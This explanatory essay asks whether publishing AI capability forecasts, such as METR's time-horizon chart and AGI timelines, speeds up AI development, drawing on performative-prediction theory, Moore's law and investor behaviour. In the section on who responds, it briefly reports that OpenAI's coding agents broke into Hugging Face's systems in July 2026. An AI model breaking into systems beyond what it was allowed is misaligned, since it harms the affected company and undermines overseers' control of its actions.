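# Do published forecasts of AI capabilities speed up AI development?

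## What the question asks

A capability forecast is a published claim about when artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do something, or how fast their abilities will grow. Many such forecasts concern *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. A *timeline* is a forecast of when a named level of AI will arrive, given either as a date or as probabilities over the possible dates.

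Both the people who build AI and the people who try to make it safe read forecasts of AI capabilities. If either group acts differently because of a forecast, publishing it may change when those capabilities arrive or how ready the world is for them. People who work on AI safety, some of whom publish forecasts themselves, have argued for years about whether this happens and whether it does harm.

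### Surveys, trend lines and scenarios

Expert surveys collect date estimates from many researchers and report the median. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues of thousands of AI researchers. The median date for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, was 2047, which was 13 years sooner than in a survey one year earlier. The same respondents put the full automation of labour at 2116, and the framing of a question alone can shift an answer by ten to 15 years, so a survey date means little without the exact milestone.

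A trend extrapolation takes a series of past measurements and continues the line. For example, *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, uses measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It finds that scores on METR's main measure were growing about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, but still says the current rate suggests a median of three years to AGI. Getting that date from the measurements requires deciding what score would amount to AGI and whether the growth will hold until then.

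A written scenario, such as *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, describes the future as a story with dated events, so readers get a path as well as a date. Sarma and colleagues think governments should treat every AGI forecast somewhat like a scenario, as a plausible and consequential case to prepare for, the way defence planners prepare for a war they do not expect.

### The time horizon

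METR measures an AI system's *time horizon*, the length of task that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the working time a skilled human needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, then takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, which limits the effect of one very slow person. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

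The tasks vary widely. In the AXRP interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, describes picking out which of several files probably holds a password, which takes a person a few seconds. Writing a short script to process a table of data takes minutes. Repairing a neural network whose internal word representations are in scrambled order takes an engineer about eight hours.

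The AI system then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In simplified form:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log h − log t)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 0.8 on the same curve, and it is always shorter than h.

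In September 2025 Rein put the best systems at about two hours, with a doubling time of seven months over the preceding five or six years. By May 2026 METR had added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at no less than 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Because the 16 hours is a lower bound, it is a poor basis for calculating a new growth rate.

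METR then added harder tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, the additions include more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. The article gives the doubling time as four months. Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but the models were weaker where success depends on judgment. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

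A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the system works alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't mean that the system can do two days of an employee's job, because METR's human testers come to each task without background knowledge, much as a new hire would, and the tasks have clear success criteria that a computer can check. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks around that length, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

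Time horizons also have statistical problems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate therefore seems more reliable than the horizons, although ErnestScribbler notes that the doubling time could also be wrong if METR's human testers were stronger on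 the harder tasks.

There is more disagreement about whether the trend describes ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares it with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and argues that real research tasks are messier and that the gap between forecast and practice is widening. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's own capability index. This matters because investors and officials act on the chart as they understand it, which may differ from what METR measured.

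### Dates, measurements and technical ideas

People who worry about "publishing on capabilities" may mean quite different things: a predicted date, such as AGI in three years; a measurement of present systems, such as a 16-hour time horizon; or a technical idea that helps build better systems, such as a new training method.

Dates and measurements speed up AI development mainly by changing what readers believe, which can attract more effort to the work. A reader who concludes that AI is nearer or more valuable than he thought may then decide to invest, hire, or write a law. Someone who already believed this has little reason to change course. A technical idea makes existing effort more productive, so a researcher with the same budget and expectations can use it to build a more capable system next month.

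Information about AI capabilities is not always easy to separate from information that helps people improve them. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano (2023) argued for publishing much more about what AI agents can do (an agent here is a language model that works through a task in steps, often with software tools). He had a stake in this, having helped set up the evaluation team that later became METR. He would publish test tasks, results, and small improvements in agent design where these are hard to separate from the results. He grants that a measurement can also help developers directly, because a clear account of where a system fails may suggest how to fix it, but he thinks most of the acceleration comes through increased interest and investment.

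People also disagree about how much a single technical idea matters. Christiano points out that "chain of thought", having a model write out its reasoning before it answers, appeared several times independently within two months of OpenAI releasing its language model GPT-3 in 2020, so keeping one discoverer quiet would have achieved little. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* rejects the broader defence that pushing capabilities matters little if others will soon do the same work, and argues that the harm is much greater than it may appear.

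Anthropic and METR had to draw the line in practice in 2026, when Anthropic let METR examine its internal research for 11 weeks. METR published the result on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026), METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number. Anthropic's stated reason, according to METR's summary (reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*), was to remove confidential information that could advance other developers. METR therefore published the measurement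 without much of the technical detail, and it acknowledges that the public has to take its judgment on trust more than METR would like.

### Who responds

*Capability actors* are the companies, investors, researchers and governments whose work or money makes AI systems more capable. *Safety actors* are the researchers, funders, regulators and campaigners whose work makes AI safer or slows its development. A person or organization can fill both roles.

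OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's coding agents speed up further AI development. The agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that take humans two to four working hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. The document also reports that the working time OpenAI's researchers devoted to safety and alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend) grew by 77% from January to September, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. A forecast that made OpenAI's managers expect powerful AI sooner could plausibly lead them to spend more on both speeding up AI development and safety.

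Counting that 77% as an effect of forecasts would be a mistake, though. A *response* here means the change in what an actor does because a forecast was public, compared with what it would have done otherwise. OpenAI writes that the growth picked up significantly after July 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the growth came earlier, and forecasts may or may not have contributed to it. Nearly every figure for investment or safety spending has the same problem, because forecasts, new products and accidents tend to arrive together.

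### Arrival, preparation and risk

Arguments about publishing AI forecasts often conflate acceleration, preparation and risk. *Acceleration* means only that a given level of AI arrives earlier than it would have without the forecast. *Preparation* is the safety research, rules and institutions in place when it arrives. *Risk* is how likely serious harm is and how bad it would be. It depends on preparation, but also on factors such as who builds the systems and how.

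Suppose a forecast causes some level of AI to arrive in 2035 instead of 2036, and also leads a government to open a testing institute in 2031 instead of 2038. The forecast has sped up AI by a year, but the world is also better prepared when it arrives. Whether the risk is lower depends on what the institute achieves and on what else the extra year would have allowed. A forecast can also be *self-fulfilling*, if publishing it makes the predicted outcome more likely, or *self-defeating*, if publishing it makes that outcome less likely, and either effect can be good or bad.

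The word "should" can also cause confusion, because it could refer to a prediction or a decision. Whether we should expect forecasts to speed up AI is a prediction about how people behave, while whether forecasters should publish is a decision that depends on risk as well as speed. Both questions need an answer, because publishing a forecast may still be right even if we expect it to speed up AI.

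The case against publishing assumes an *asymmetric response*, in which news that powerful AI is near spurs people advancing AI capabilities proportionally more than people working on safety. AI would then arrive sooner and preparation would not keep up, so publishing would do harm even if the forecast were accurate and the forecaster meant well.

According to the counter-case, even if the responses are unequal, this doesn't settle the matter, because the inequality shifts dates and risks only by degree. Preparation can still be greater on the earlier date than it would have been on the later one. Some of the lost time may also be regained through slower progress later (the *payback*), because developers will already have made the easy improvements.

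## How a forecast can change the date it predicts

A prediction about people can change what those people do, whereas predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. Merton (1948) made this comparison in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* and illustrated the point with an invented bank. The bank is sound when a rumour spreads in 1932 that it is about to fail. Depositors who believe the rumour line up to withdraw their savings, the lines alarm other depositors, and the bank collapses within two days.

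Merton, a sociologist, defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true. Events then seem to prove the predictor right, so the error persists. He applied the idea mainly to racial discrimination. White trade unionists kept black workers out of their unions because they saw them as strikebreakers, and the exclusion left many of those workers with little choice but to take strikers' jobs. In a footnote he called the opposite case, the self-defeating forecast, a "suicidal prophecy".

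Even a forecast that is correct when made can speed up AI. If a forecaster sees that AI is nearer than investors think, publishing the date may lead investors to spend more, and AI then arrives even sooner than the forecaster expected. Merton's definition leaves this case out, but the case matters for careful forecasters because they can't avoid it by being accurate.

### When a public forecast can still be correct

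In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because any authoritative forecast would set off activity that changed the outcome. *Reflexive Prediction*, a reply by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani to one of their critics, describes the apparent problem with correcting for this effect as an infinite regress, in which the forecaster adjusts the number to allow for the public's reaction, the public reacts to the adjusted number, and so on.

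Grunberg and Modigliani had offered a way out in 1954, as had Herbert Simon in the same year. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of later work, explain the argument. A private prediction, which the forecaster keeps to himself, changes nothing. A public prediction ŷ leads to some outcome y, and a response function R gives the outcome for each possible prediction:

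y = R(ŷ)

The public prediction is correct when ŷ = R(ŷ), meaning that the forecast comes true once its own effect is counted. A value that satisfies this equation is called a *fixed point* of R.

At least one fixed point exists if the outcome has to stay within set limits and R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Suppose AI has to arrive between 2027 and 2100. If the forecast is 2027, AI can't arrive before the forecast date, and if the forecast is 2100, it can't arrive after it. So as the forecast moves gradually from 2027 to 2100, the arrival date minus the forecast date starts at zero or above and ends at zero or below. Because R is continuous, this difference must equal zero for at least one forecast, and that forecast is right. Simon used the same reasoning for election polls, which can push voters towards the leader or the underdog.

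AI might also never arrive, so the date has no upper limit. Forecasters can avoid this problem by giving the probability that AI arrives by a certain year, such as 2040, because a probability always lies between zero and one.

### A worked example

Suppose people expect AI in 2050, but it would in fact arrive in 2040 if nobody published a forecast. Suppose also that each year by which a forecast undercuts 2050 attracts enough money and talent to bring arrival forward by 0.3 years. All these numbers are invented. The response function is then:

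arrival = 2040 − 0.3 × (2050 − forecast)

If a forecaster privately works out the correct date, 2040, and publishes it, the forecast is ten years earlier than people expected, so AI arrives three years early, in 2037. For the published forecast to be right, it has to equal the arrival date that results from publishing it. Setting the two equal gives 0.7 × forecast = 1425, so the self-consistent forecast is about 2035.7.

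Now suppose the forecast mainly alarms governments, and each year of undercutting delays arrival by 0.3 years instead, so the minus sign in front of 0.3 becomes a plus. If the published forecast is 2040, arrival then comes in 2043, and the self-consistent forecast is about 2042.3.

| Published forecast | Arrival if forecasts speed AI up | Arrival if forecasts slow AI down |
|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 2040 | 2040 |
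| 2042.3 | 2037.7 | **2042.3** |
| 2040 | 2037 | 2043 |
| 2035.7 | **2035.7** | 2044.3 |
| 2030 | 2034 | 2046 |

With the accelerating response, a forecast only partly fulfils itself. If an alarmist publishes a forecast of 2030, AI arrives in 2034, six years earlier than it would have without the forecast but four years later than he predicted. Only a forecast of 2035.7 is self-fulfilling in Merton's full sense, because publishing it makes an otherwise false prediction come true.

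Whether a forecast looks self-fulfilling or self-defeating can depend on its wording. If publishing a forecast moves AI's arrival from 2040 to 2037, "AI will arrive by 2040" comes true with three years to spare, but "AI will arrive in 2040" becomes false. It's usually clearer to ask how far the date moved.

How far it moves depends on what readers believed beforehand. If they already expected AI in 2040, publishing 2040 would change nothing. If they expected it in 2030 and responded at the same rate, the 2040 forecast would cool their enthusiasm and delay AI by three years. More generally, if T is the date without a forecast, E the date people expect and r the response per year, the self-consistent forecast is:

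T − r(E − T) / (1 − r)

A stronger response moves this date quickly. Raising r from 0.3 to 0.5 shifts it from 2035.7 to 2030.

### Finding the self-consistent date

Unlike the forecaster in the example, real forecasters don't know the response function. One option is to publish a forecast, see what happens and revise it. Machine learning researchers face a version of this problem when a model's predictions affect the behaviour it is meant to predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions *performative* in *Performative Prediction* (2020). For example, when a bank's model predicts that a borrower is likely to default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

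Developers usually deal with this by retraining the model on new data. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining would leave it unchanged. They proved that repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if predictions influence the data weakly enough and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. For a forecast of a single date, scored by squared error, the influence is weak enough if moving the forecast by a year moves the arrival date by less than a year.

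The accelerating example meets this condition. A forecaster who starts at 2040 and keeps replacing the forecast with the arrival date it would produce gets 2037, then 2036.1, then 2035.8, and each step removes 70% of the remaining error. If making the forecast a year earlier instead delayed AI by 1.5 years, the same procedure would give 2055, then 2032.5, then about 2066. A self-consistent forecast of 2046 still exists, but each step lands further from it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a more recent survey, adds that retraining can also settle on a stable model that is far from the best one.

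There are two reasons to be careful about applying this to AI forecasts. First, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that in the basic theory, a given model always leads to the same data, regardless of which models were used before it. But if investors build data centres because of a forecast of 2037, the data centres will still be there after the forecaster changes his mind. Second, a bank's model makes a separate prediction about each borrower, while an AGI timeline is one public statement about a whole field, which makes it more like the economic forecasts that Grunberg and Modigliani studied.

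### When no forecast is right

Political responses to a forecast can produce the jumps that the 1954 result rules out. Suppose any forecast earlier than 2035 would lead governments to sign a treaty that delays AI until 2045, but if the forecast were 2035 or later, they would do nothing and AI would arrive in 2032. Every date the forecaster could publish would then be wrong. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some critics think the 1954 result rarely applies because smooth responses are so unlike real social behaviour.

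This objection may be too strong for AI. A treaty either exists or doesn't, but the chance of getting one could rise gradually as the forecast date gets closer, and the average arrival date would then change gradually too. But uncertainty creates its own problem. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

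Perdomo (2025) proves a more hopeful result in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. A forecaster can always make *calibrated* predictions, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, by partly randomising which prediction to publish. This holds even if a small change in the prediction can make the response jump. But the forecaster has to learn from many rounds of publishing predictions and observing outcomes, and AGI arrives at most once, so the method seems better suited to forecasts made repeatedly, such as those of next quarter's test scores.

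Forecasters also need to know how far readers will believe them. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, considers this requirement so demanding that forecasters may never find the correct forecast even if it exists. In the accelerating example, suppose the forecaster publishes 2035.7 but readers move their expectations only halfway from 2050 towards it. AI then arrives in about 2037.9, while the self-consistent forecast for these more sceptical readers would have been about 2038.2.

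Palacio-Vera also distinguishes people who do what they expect others to do ("trackers"), such as depositors in a bank run, from people who do the opposite ("hermits"), such as drivers avoiding a busy road. If nearly everyone is a tracker, a forecast that everyone believes can come true even where no correct private forecast was possible, because the outcome depends on which forecast people believe. AI investors would be trackers to the extent that they invest because they expect others to. The response could then be much steeper than 0.3, and either an early or a late date might come true if people believed it.

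### Why accuracy can mislead

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner observe that, once predictions affect outcomes, a forecaster can be right either by learning what is going to happen or by steering events towards the forecast. This matters because people naturally judge forecasters by whether they turn out to be right. In the accelerating example, a forecaster who publishes 2035.7 is exactly right, but publishing that date brings AI's arrival forward by more than four years. A forecaster who publishes 2040 is wrong by three years, even though AI would have arrived in 2040 without the forecast.

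Rewarding accuracy can make this worse. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time if the forecaster announces 50%, and each extra percentage point announced raises the true chance by 0.3 points. The self-consistent forecast is about 64%. But a forecaster who wants the lowest squared error should announce 75%, even though heads will then come up only 67.5% of the time. Exaggerating adds some error because the forecast no longer matches the true chance, but it removes more by making the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict.

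*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) finds that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast that earns the best score is almost never the self-consistent one, even under scoring rules that reward honesty when forecasts have no influence. Most AI forecasters probably have too little influence for this to matter, but a prize for accuracy would give a forecaster whose dates do affect investment a small incentive to exaggerate.

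### Moore's law

Moore's law is the usual example of a technology forecast that helped to fulfil itself. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that a single chip might hold 65,000 components by 1975, which required the number to double every year. According to the Computer History Museum's *2015*, Moore reported in 1975 that the industry had kept up, he lowered the expected rate to a doubling every two years, and chipmakers came to see the law as a benchmark they had to meet to stay ahead of competitors.

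Moore himself thought his forecast had helped cause the progress it predicted. Sarma and colleagues quote him as saying that once something like this is established, "it becomes more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every firm knows it will fall behind if it drops off the curve. According to van Gerven, in *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, he also said that the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress". Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore’s Law*, also traces how the prediction became self-fulfilling, and complains that scholars tend to treat the trend as natural and study only its effects.

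Moore's law plausibly affected the pace of chip development by helping companies coordinate. Making chips takes many interdependent steps, and different companies supply the tools and materials for them. A toolmaker has no customers if it is two years early and delays everyone if it is two years late. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* describes an author named Brock's view that the leading institutions in effect "legislated" the law because it helped them coordinate. The industry eventually wrote its expectations into roadmaps. *Prolegomena To Any Future Device Physics* (2021) dates the first national roadmap to 1992, after a workshop held while Moore was technology chair of the industry's association, and an international roadmap ran from 1998 to 2013.

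According to IEEE Spectrum, the writer Kevin Kelly takes the opposing view that the trend was inherent in the materials of microelectronics, and that people could do little to speed it up or perhaps even slow it down. Competition could also explain much of the progress without any shared forecast. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) describes dozens of companies racing to improve chips, many of which went bankrupt while the field advanced. It also quotes Carver Mead, who did early studies of Moore's law, as saying that the law is about human belief and the energy people put behind it.

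Nobody can rerun the history of the chip industry without Moore's forecast, so we can't measure the forecast's contribution separately. The timing helps a little, because components doubled every year for a decade, long before the first roadmap. Formal coordination therefore can't explain the early progress, although informal imitation might. The forecast followed the industry as well as leading it. Moore halved his predicted pace of doubling in 1975, and *A Universal Multi-Hierarchy Figure-of-Merit for On-Chip Computing and Communications* (2016) notes that the international roadmap later adjusted its predictions several times to match a slowing trend. The measure used for the law also changed, from the number of components to transistor size and speed. These corrections shouldn't have been necessary if belief in the forecast had set the pace.

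Moore's law is therefore fairly good evidence that a shared forecast can coordinate an industry, but poor evidence that technology will advance at whatever rate people expect. It is even weaker evidence about the effect of forecasting a date for AGI. A chip toolmaker could plan its next product around a two-year doubling, but a supplier can learn very little from "AGI in 2035" about what to build next year, and people disagree about what would count as AGI. METR's time-horizon trend is more like Moore's law, because it has a steady rate and a next value that a company can try to reach.

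### Feedback from AGI forecasts

Sarma and colleagues use Moore's law to argue that AGI forecasts affect the development they predict. They say optimistic forecasts attract funding and talent and signal that regulation is urgent, which may accelerate development. Pessimistic forecasts may reduce investment or make people complacent, which may slow development.

Funding and talent fit this account better than regulation does. A regulator who feels urgency could just as easily slow AI down, as in the second half of the worked example. The effect of complacency is also unclear, since a government that thinks AGI is far away may neglect safety rules while companies keep building AI. The RAND passage presents these effects as possibilities and doesn't estimate their size. Language models wrote most of the report's first draft, which RAND's researchers then checked and revised, so the passage is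 best read as a summary of a common view.

The RAND report says this feedback could be useful, because shared timelines could help people coordinate safety research and regulation as well as investment, much as the roadmap helped chipmakers. It also warns that optimistic or pessimistic stories can reinforce themselves, whether or not anyone intends them to (*AI 2027* denies any such intent), or can provoke regulation with unintended effects. Forecasters and AI companies also share social circles and incentives, so they may make the same mistakes. RAND would like more forecasts to show how the date depends on policy and investment.

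The danger of shared mistakes bears on one of RAND's own main findings. Expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and Sarma and colleagues think this agreement between independent methods strengthens the signal. They also rate capital investment as one of the more robust signs of where AI is heading. But the computing models use hardware investment as an input, and survey respondents and market traders can read the same famous forecasts. If one of those forecasts persuades companies to spend more, the models will correctly produce earlier dates, because the extra hardware brings AI closer. If it only persuades survey respondents to change their guesses, the new survey will look like independent confirmation even though it partly repeats the forecast.

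## How AI companies and investors respond

The most direct way for a forecast to speed up AI is to attract investment. Investors have to believe the forecast and spend more on AI because of it, and the extra money has to buy progress instead of just raising the price of chips. A forecast might also draw people into the field, steer research towards whatever the forecasters measure, or teach the forecasters' staff things they later use to build AI.

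Most of the evidence concerns METR's time-horizon chart, which plots each leading model's time horizon against its release date. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) included the first version of the chart and projected that, if the trend held, AI systems would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

### Investors and the METR chart

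The clearest example of an investor relying on the chart is *2026*, an essay that the venture capital firm Sequoia addressed to startup founders in January of that year. Sequoia defines AGI loosely, as the ability to "figure things out", and thinks AI agents already have it. It calls these agents' performance the "one exponential curve to bet on" and cites METR's seven-month doubling time. It extends the curve to predict that agents will reliably do a day's worth of expert work by 2028, a year's worth by 2034 and a century's worth by 2037.

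The first of these dates is simple to reproduce. Sequoia thinks agents can already work reliably for about 30 minutes. Four doublings turn 30 minutes into eight hours, and at seven months each they take a little over two years. The date for a century of work is much more speculative, because a hundred years of work is about 200,000 hours, while the longest tasks in METR's original set took people around 30 hours. In a note published that same month (METR, 2026), one of the chart's main authors warns against reading too much into it. He points out that all the longer tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months require collaboration, so different reasonable extrapolations could give quite different trends. He also mentions that when OpenAI tested models on paid freelance software jobs, the price of a job did not correlate with how often the models succeeded at it,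 which should worry investors in particular.

Citing the forecast, Sequoia advises founders to build products that do work instead of chatting about it, to charge for the finished work, and to treat the ambitious version of their plans as the realistic one. This is stronger evidence than most examples offer, because the advice is public and rests partly on a capability forecast. But we don't know whether the chart led Sequoia to make any investment it would otherwise have turned down. The essay lists products already on sale in medicine, law, recruiting and other fields, and a firm already enthusiastic about such products would have good reason to cite a chart that supports them.

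Press accounts make larger claims. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a reprint of a 2026 New York Times article, describes the chart as an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors. It reports that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope of keeping the curve going up, and calls it "only a slight exaggeration" to say that the chart is holding up the global stock market. The article is good evidence that investors pay attention to the chart, but it doesn't identify any investor who bought shares or any company that raised its budget because of the chart. AI companies want more capable models anyway, and the capabilities that the curve measures would rise even if nobody charted them.

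The same article describes a METR experiment with less encouraging results. Software developers using AI tools in 2025 thought the tools made them about 20% faster, but they were 19% slower. AI sceptics seized on this result just as optimists seized on the chart, yet spending on AI kept growing. If investors simply followed METR's findings, they might have hesitated. It seems more likely that they favoured the findings that suited them, or that other things mattered more.

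Good evidence that a forecast changed a decision would be, for example, an investment memo, a budget revised soon after publication, or an investor's account of what he had planned to do before. A citation of the forecast is much weaker evidence. Many readers associate *AI 2027* with METR's chart, for instance, but the *AI 2027* team has said that it had formed its views on timelines and mostly finished its scenario before the chart was published, so the chart did not cause those views. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post, criticises the chart. Its author suspects from anecdotes that the chart has influenced major investment decisions, but admits to never having been in a boardroom where anyone made one.

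Some critics think the chart now helps the AI industry more than the public. One of them, a researcher who wrote a task for METR's test suite, argued in 2026 that companies, investors and suppliers can see from the chart where the profits will be, while ordinary people who use AI every day already have a fair idea of what it can do. Venture capitalists also copy each other, so many could follow a firm as prominent as Sequoia, which would make them "trackers" in Palacio-Vera's sense. The researcher concludes that the chart probably increases risk, though he isn't sure, and he grants that governments also seem to learn from it.

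The copying argument is plausible, but if other firms copy Sequoia's investments, the chart matters only to the extent that it changed what Sequoia did. Removing the chart would also have made little difference if those firms would have been just as impressed by the coding agents that Sequoia praises in the same essay.

### Did publication bring in money?

People were arguing about this within weeks of the chart's publication. In April 2025, Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, argued in *Enough about AI timelines* (Elmore, 2025) that we have known for at least two years that the risk of an AI catastrophe is too high and too close. She added that most new timeline estimates don't help people who already have a strong plan. In the discussion that followed, one reader worried that an investor who came to believe in short timelines, but not in the danger, would rush to put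 "briefcases full of cash" into the AI race.

The corresponding author of a recent paper replied that he had worried about this before publishing, but didn't think his fears had come true. He didn't name the paper, but it was almost certainly METR's, whose corresponding author is Ben West. West gave several reasons:

- Few people sincerely believe that timelines are short without being scared by it. When investors talk about short timelines, they usually mean that AI companies will multiply their revenue a hundredfold in five years, not that AI could soon help someone impose a worldwide dictatorship.
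- Venture capitalists who believe the revenue story seem to want to fund startups that build products on top of another company's model. Almost all venture firms are too small to invest in the big laboratories.
- He noticed no jump in the share price of Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, when the paper came out.
- Someone like Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, probably thinks he has better information than METR could publish.

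West acknowledges that the people who contact him may not be typical. The share-price test is also weak because Nvidia was worth nearly $3 trillion at the time. A 1% rise would have added almost $30 billion to its value but been hard to distinguish from an ordinary daily change. West was also writing about a month after publication, well before the chart became famous, so his observation provides little evidence about its effect in 2026.

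His point about venture capital is stronger. Sequoia's essay fits it, because Sequoia leaves model training to the laboratories and tells founders to work on the software around the models. Such startups could still speed up AI indirectly by paying the laboratories for access to their models, and West grants that routes like this are plausible. But a startup also spends money on salaries, offices and advertising, so a dollar invested in it should do less for model development than a dollar invested in a laboratory. The restriction also doesn't apply to the stock market, where, as West notes, almost anyone can buy shares in the large technology companies.

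Revenue may explain much of the investment, even without forecasts of AGI. In a forum exchange collected in *All of Ben_West's Comments + Replies*, West quotes OpenAI's description of a cycle in which spending on computing power leads to better models, which attract customers, and the revenue pays for more computing power. OpenAI supported this with two graphs in which its computing power and revenue both roughly tripled every year. One reader replied that the similarity between the graphs is weak evidence that growth in either one causes growth in the other. The philosopher Toby Ord was a bit sceptical about what the graphs were measuring because they matched so perfectly.

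Even if the cycle works as OpenAI describes, a company has to pay for a data centre before it earns anything from it. It therefore needs some view of the future, but a sales forecast may be enough. Many investors judge AI by its profits. According to Lichtenberg (2026), Jim Covello, the head of global equity research at Goldman Sachs, asked in 2024 when all this spending would pay off and thought it would take 18 months to two years, but he was still asking in June 2026. An investor like Covello could accept METR's chart and still decline to invest, because the length of the tasks an AI system can do doesn't determine who will profit from it.

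### Spending and diminishing returns

Extra money may not speed up AI progress much. Christiano argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that many people were already trying to scale up AI as fast as they could in 2023. Their efforts had reached significantly diminishing returns, because progress also depends on things that money can't quickly supply, such as chips and trained scientists. Getting more people excited would therefore increase progress less than proportionally.

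He also thought that people who work with language models already have a good sense of what they can do, so published measurements mostly inform outsiders and have the least effect on the people most responsible for rapid progress. He was sceptical of extreme worries about acceleration more generally. Progress depends on many factors, and if each new recruit, idea, news story or popular product sped it up as much as people feared, together they would explain far more than 100% of the variation in its pace.

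Later events would refute Christiano's argument if it meant that AI companies had nearly reached the limit of what they could spend. In October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported a Goldman Sachs estimate that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would make about $300 billion in capital investments that year. In January 2026, the bank's analyst Ben Snider expected growth in AI investment to start slowing during the year (Fortune, 2026). *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) then put the four companies' plans for 2026 at 77% above their 2025 total of $410 billion. Planned growth of 77% doesn't look like a slowdown, although the $300 billion and $410 billion figures for 2025 may not cover exactly the same spending.

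Under diminishing returns, each extra dollar buys less progress than the one before, but companies may keep spending if they expect the progress to be valuable enough. There is some evidence that chips were the bottleneck. Fortune quotes an estimate by Daniel Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, that customers wanted nearly ten times as many of Nvidia's next-generation chips as were available. Fortune also calls Ives "perhaps Wall Street's biggest cheerleader" for AI, so the true ratio may be lower. But if chips are anywhere near that scarce, a new buyer mostly gets chips that someone else would have bought, until manufacturers can make more.

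The doubling time of AI systems' time horizons fell from about seven months to about four while spending rose, which would be surprising if the extra money was buying little progress. AI systems may have contributed to the faster progress by making researchers more productive, as METR believes happened at Anthropic. Figures on spending and progress alone can't separate this effect from the effect of the extra money.

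A simple model shows how much the returns matter. Suppose the speed of AI progress is proportional to annual spending S raised to some power a:

speed ∝ S^a

If a is 1, doubling the spending doubles the speed. If a is 0.5, doubling the spending makes progress only 41% faster. Now take a milestone that is five years away at the current speed, and suppose a forecast brings in an extra $10 billion every year while other spending stays constant. The milestone arrives earlier by:

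5 × (1 − (S / (S + 10))^a) years, with S in billions of dollars

| Annual spending without the forecast | Time gained if a = 1 | Time gained if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 2.5 years | 1.5 years |
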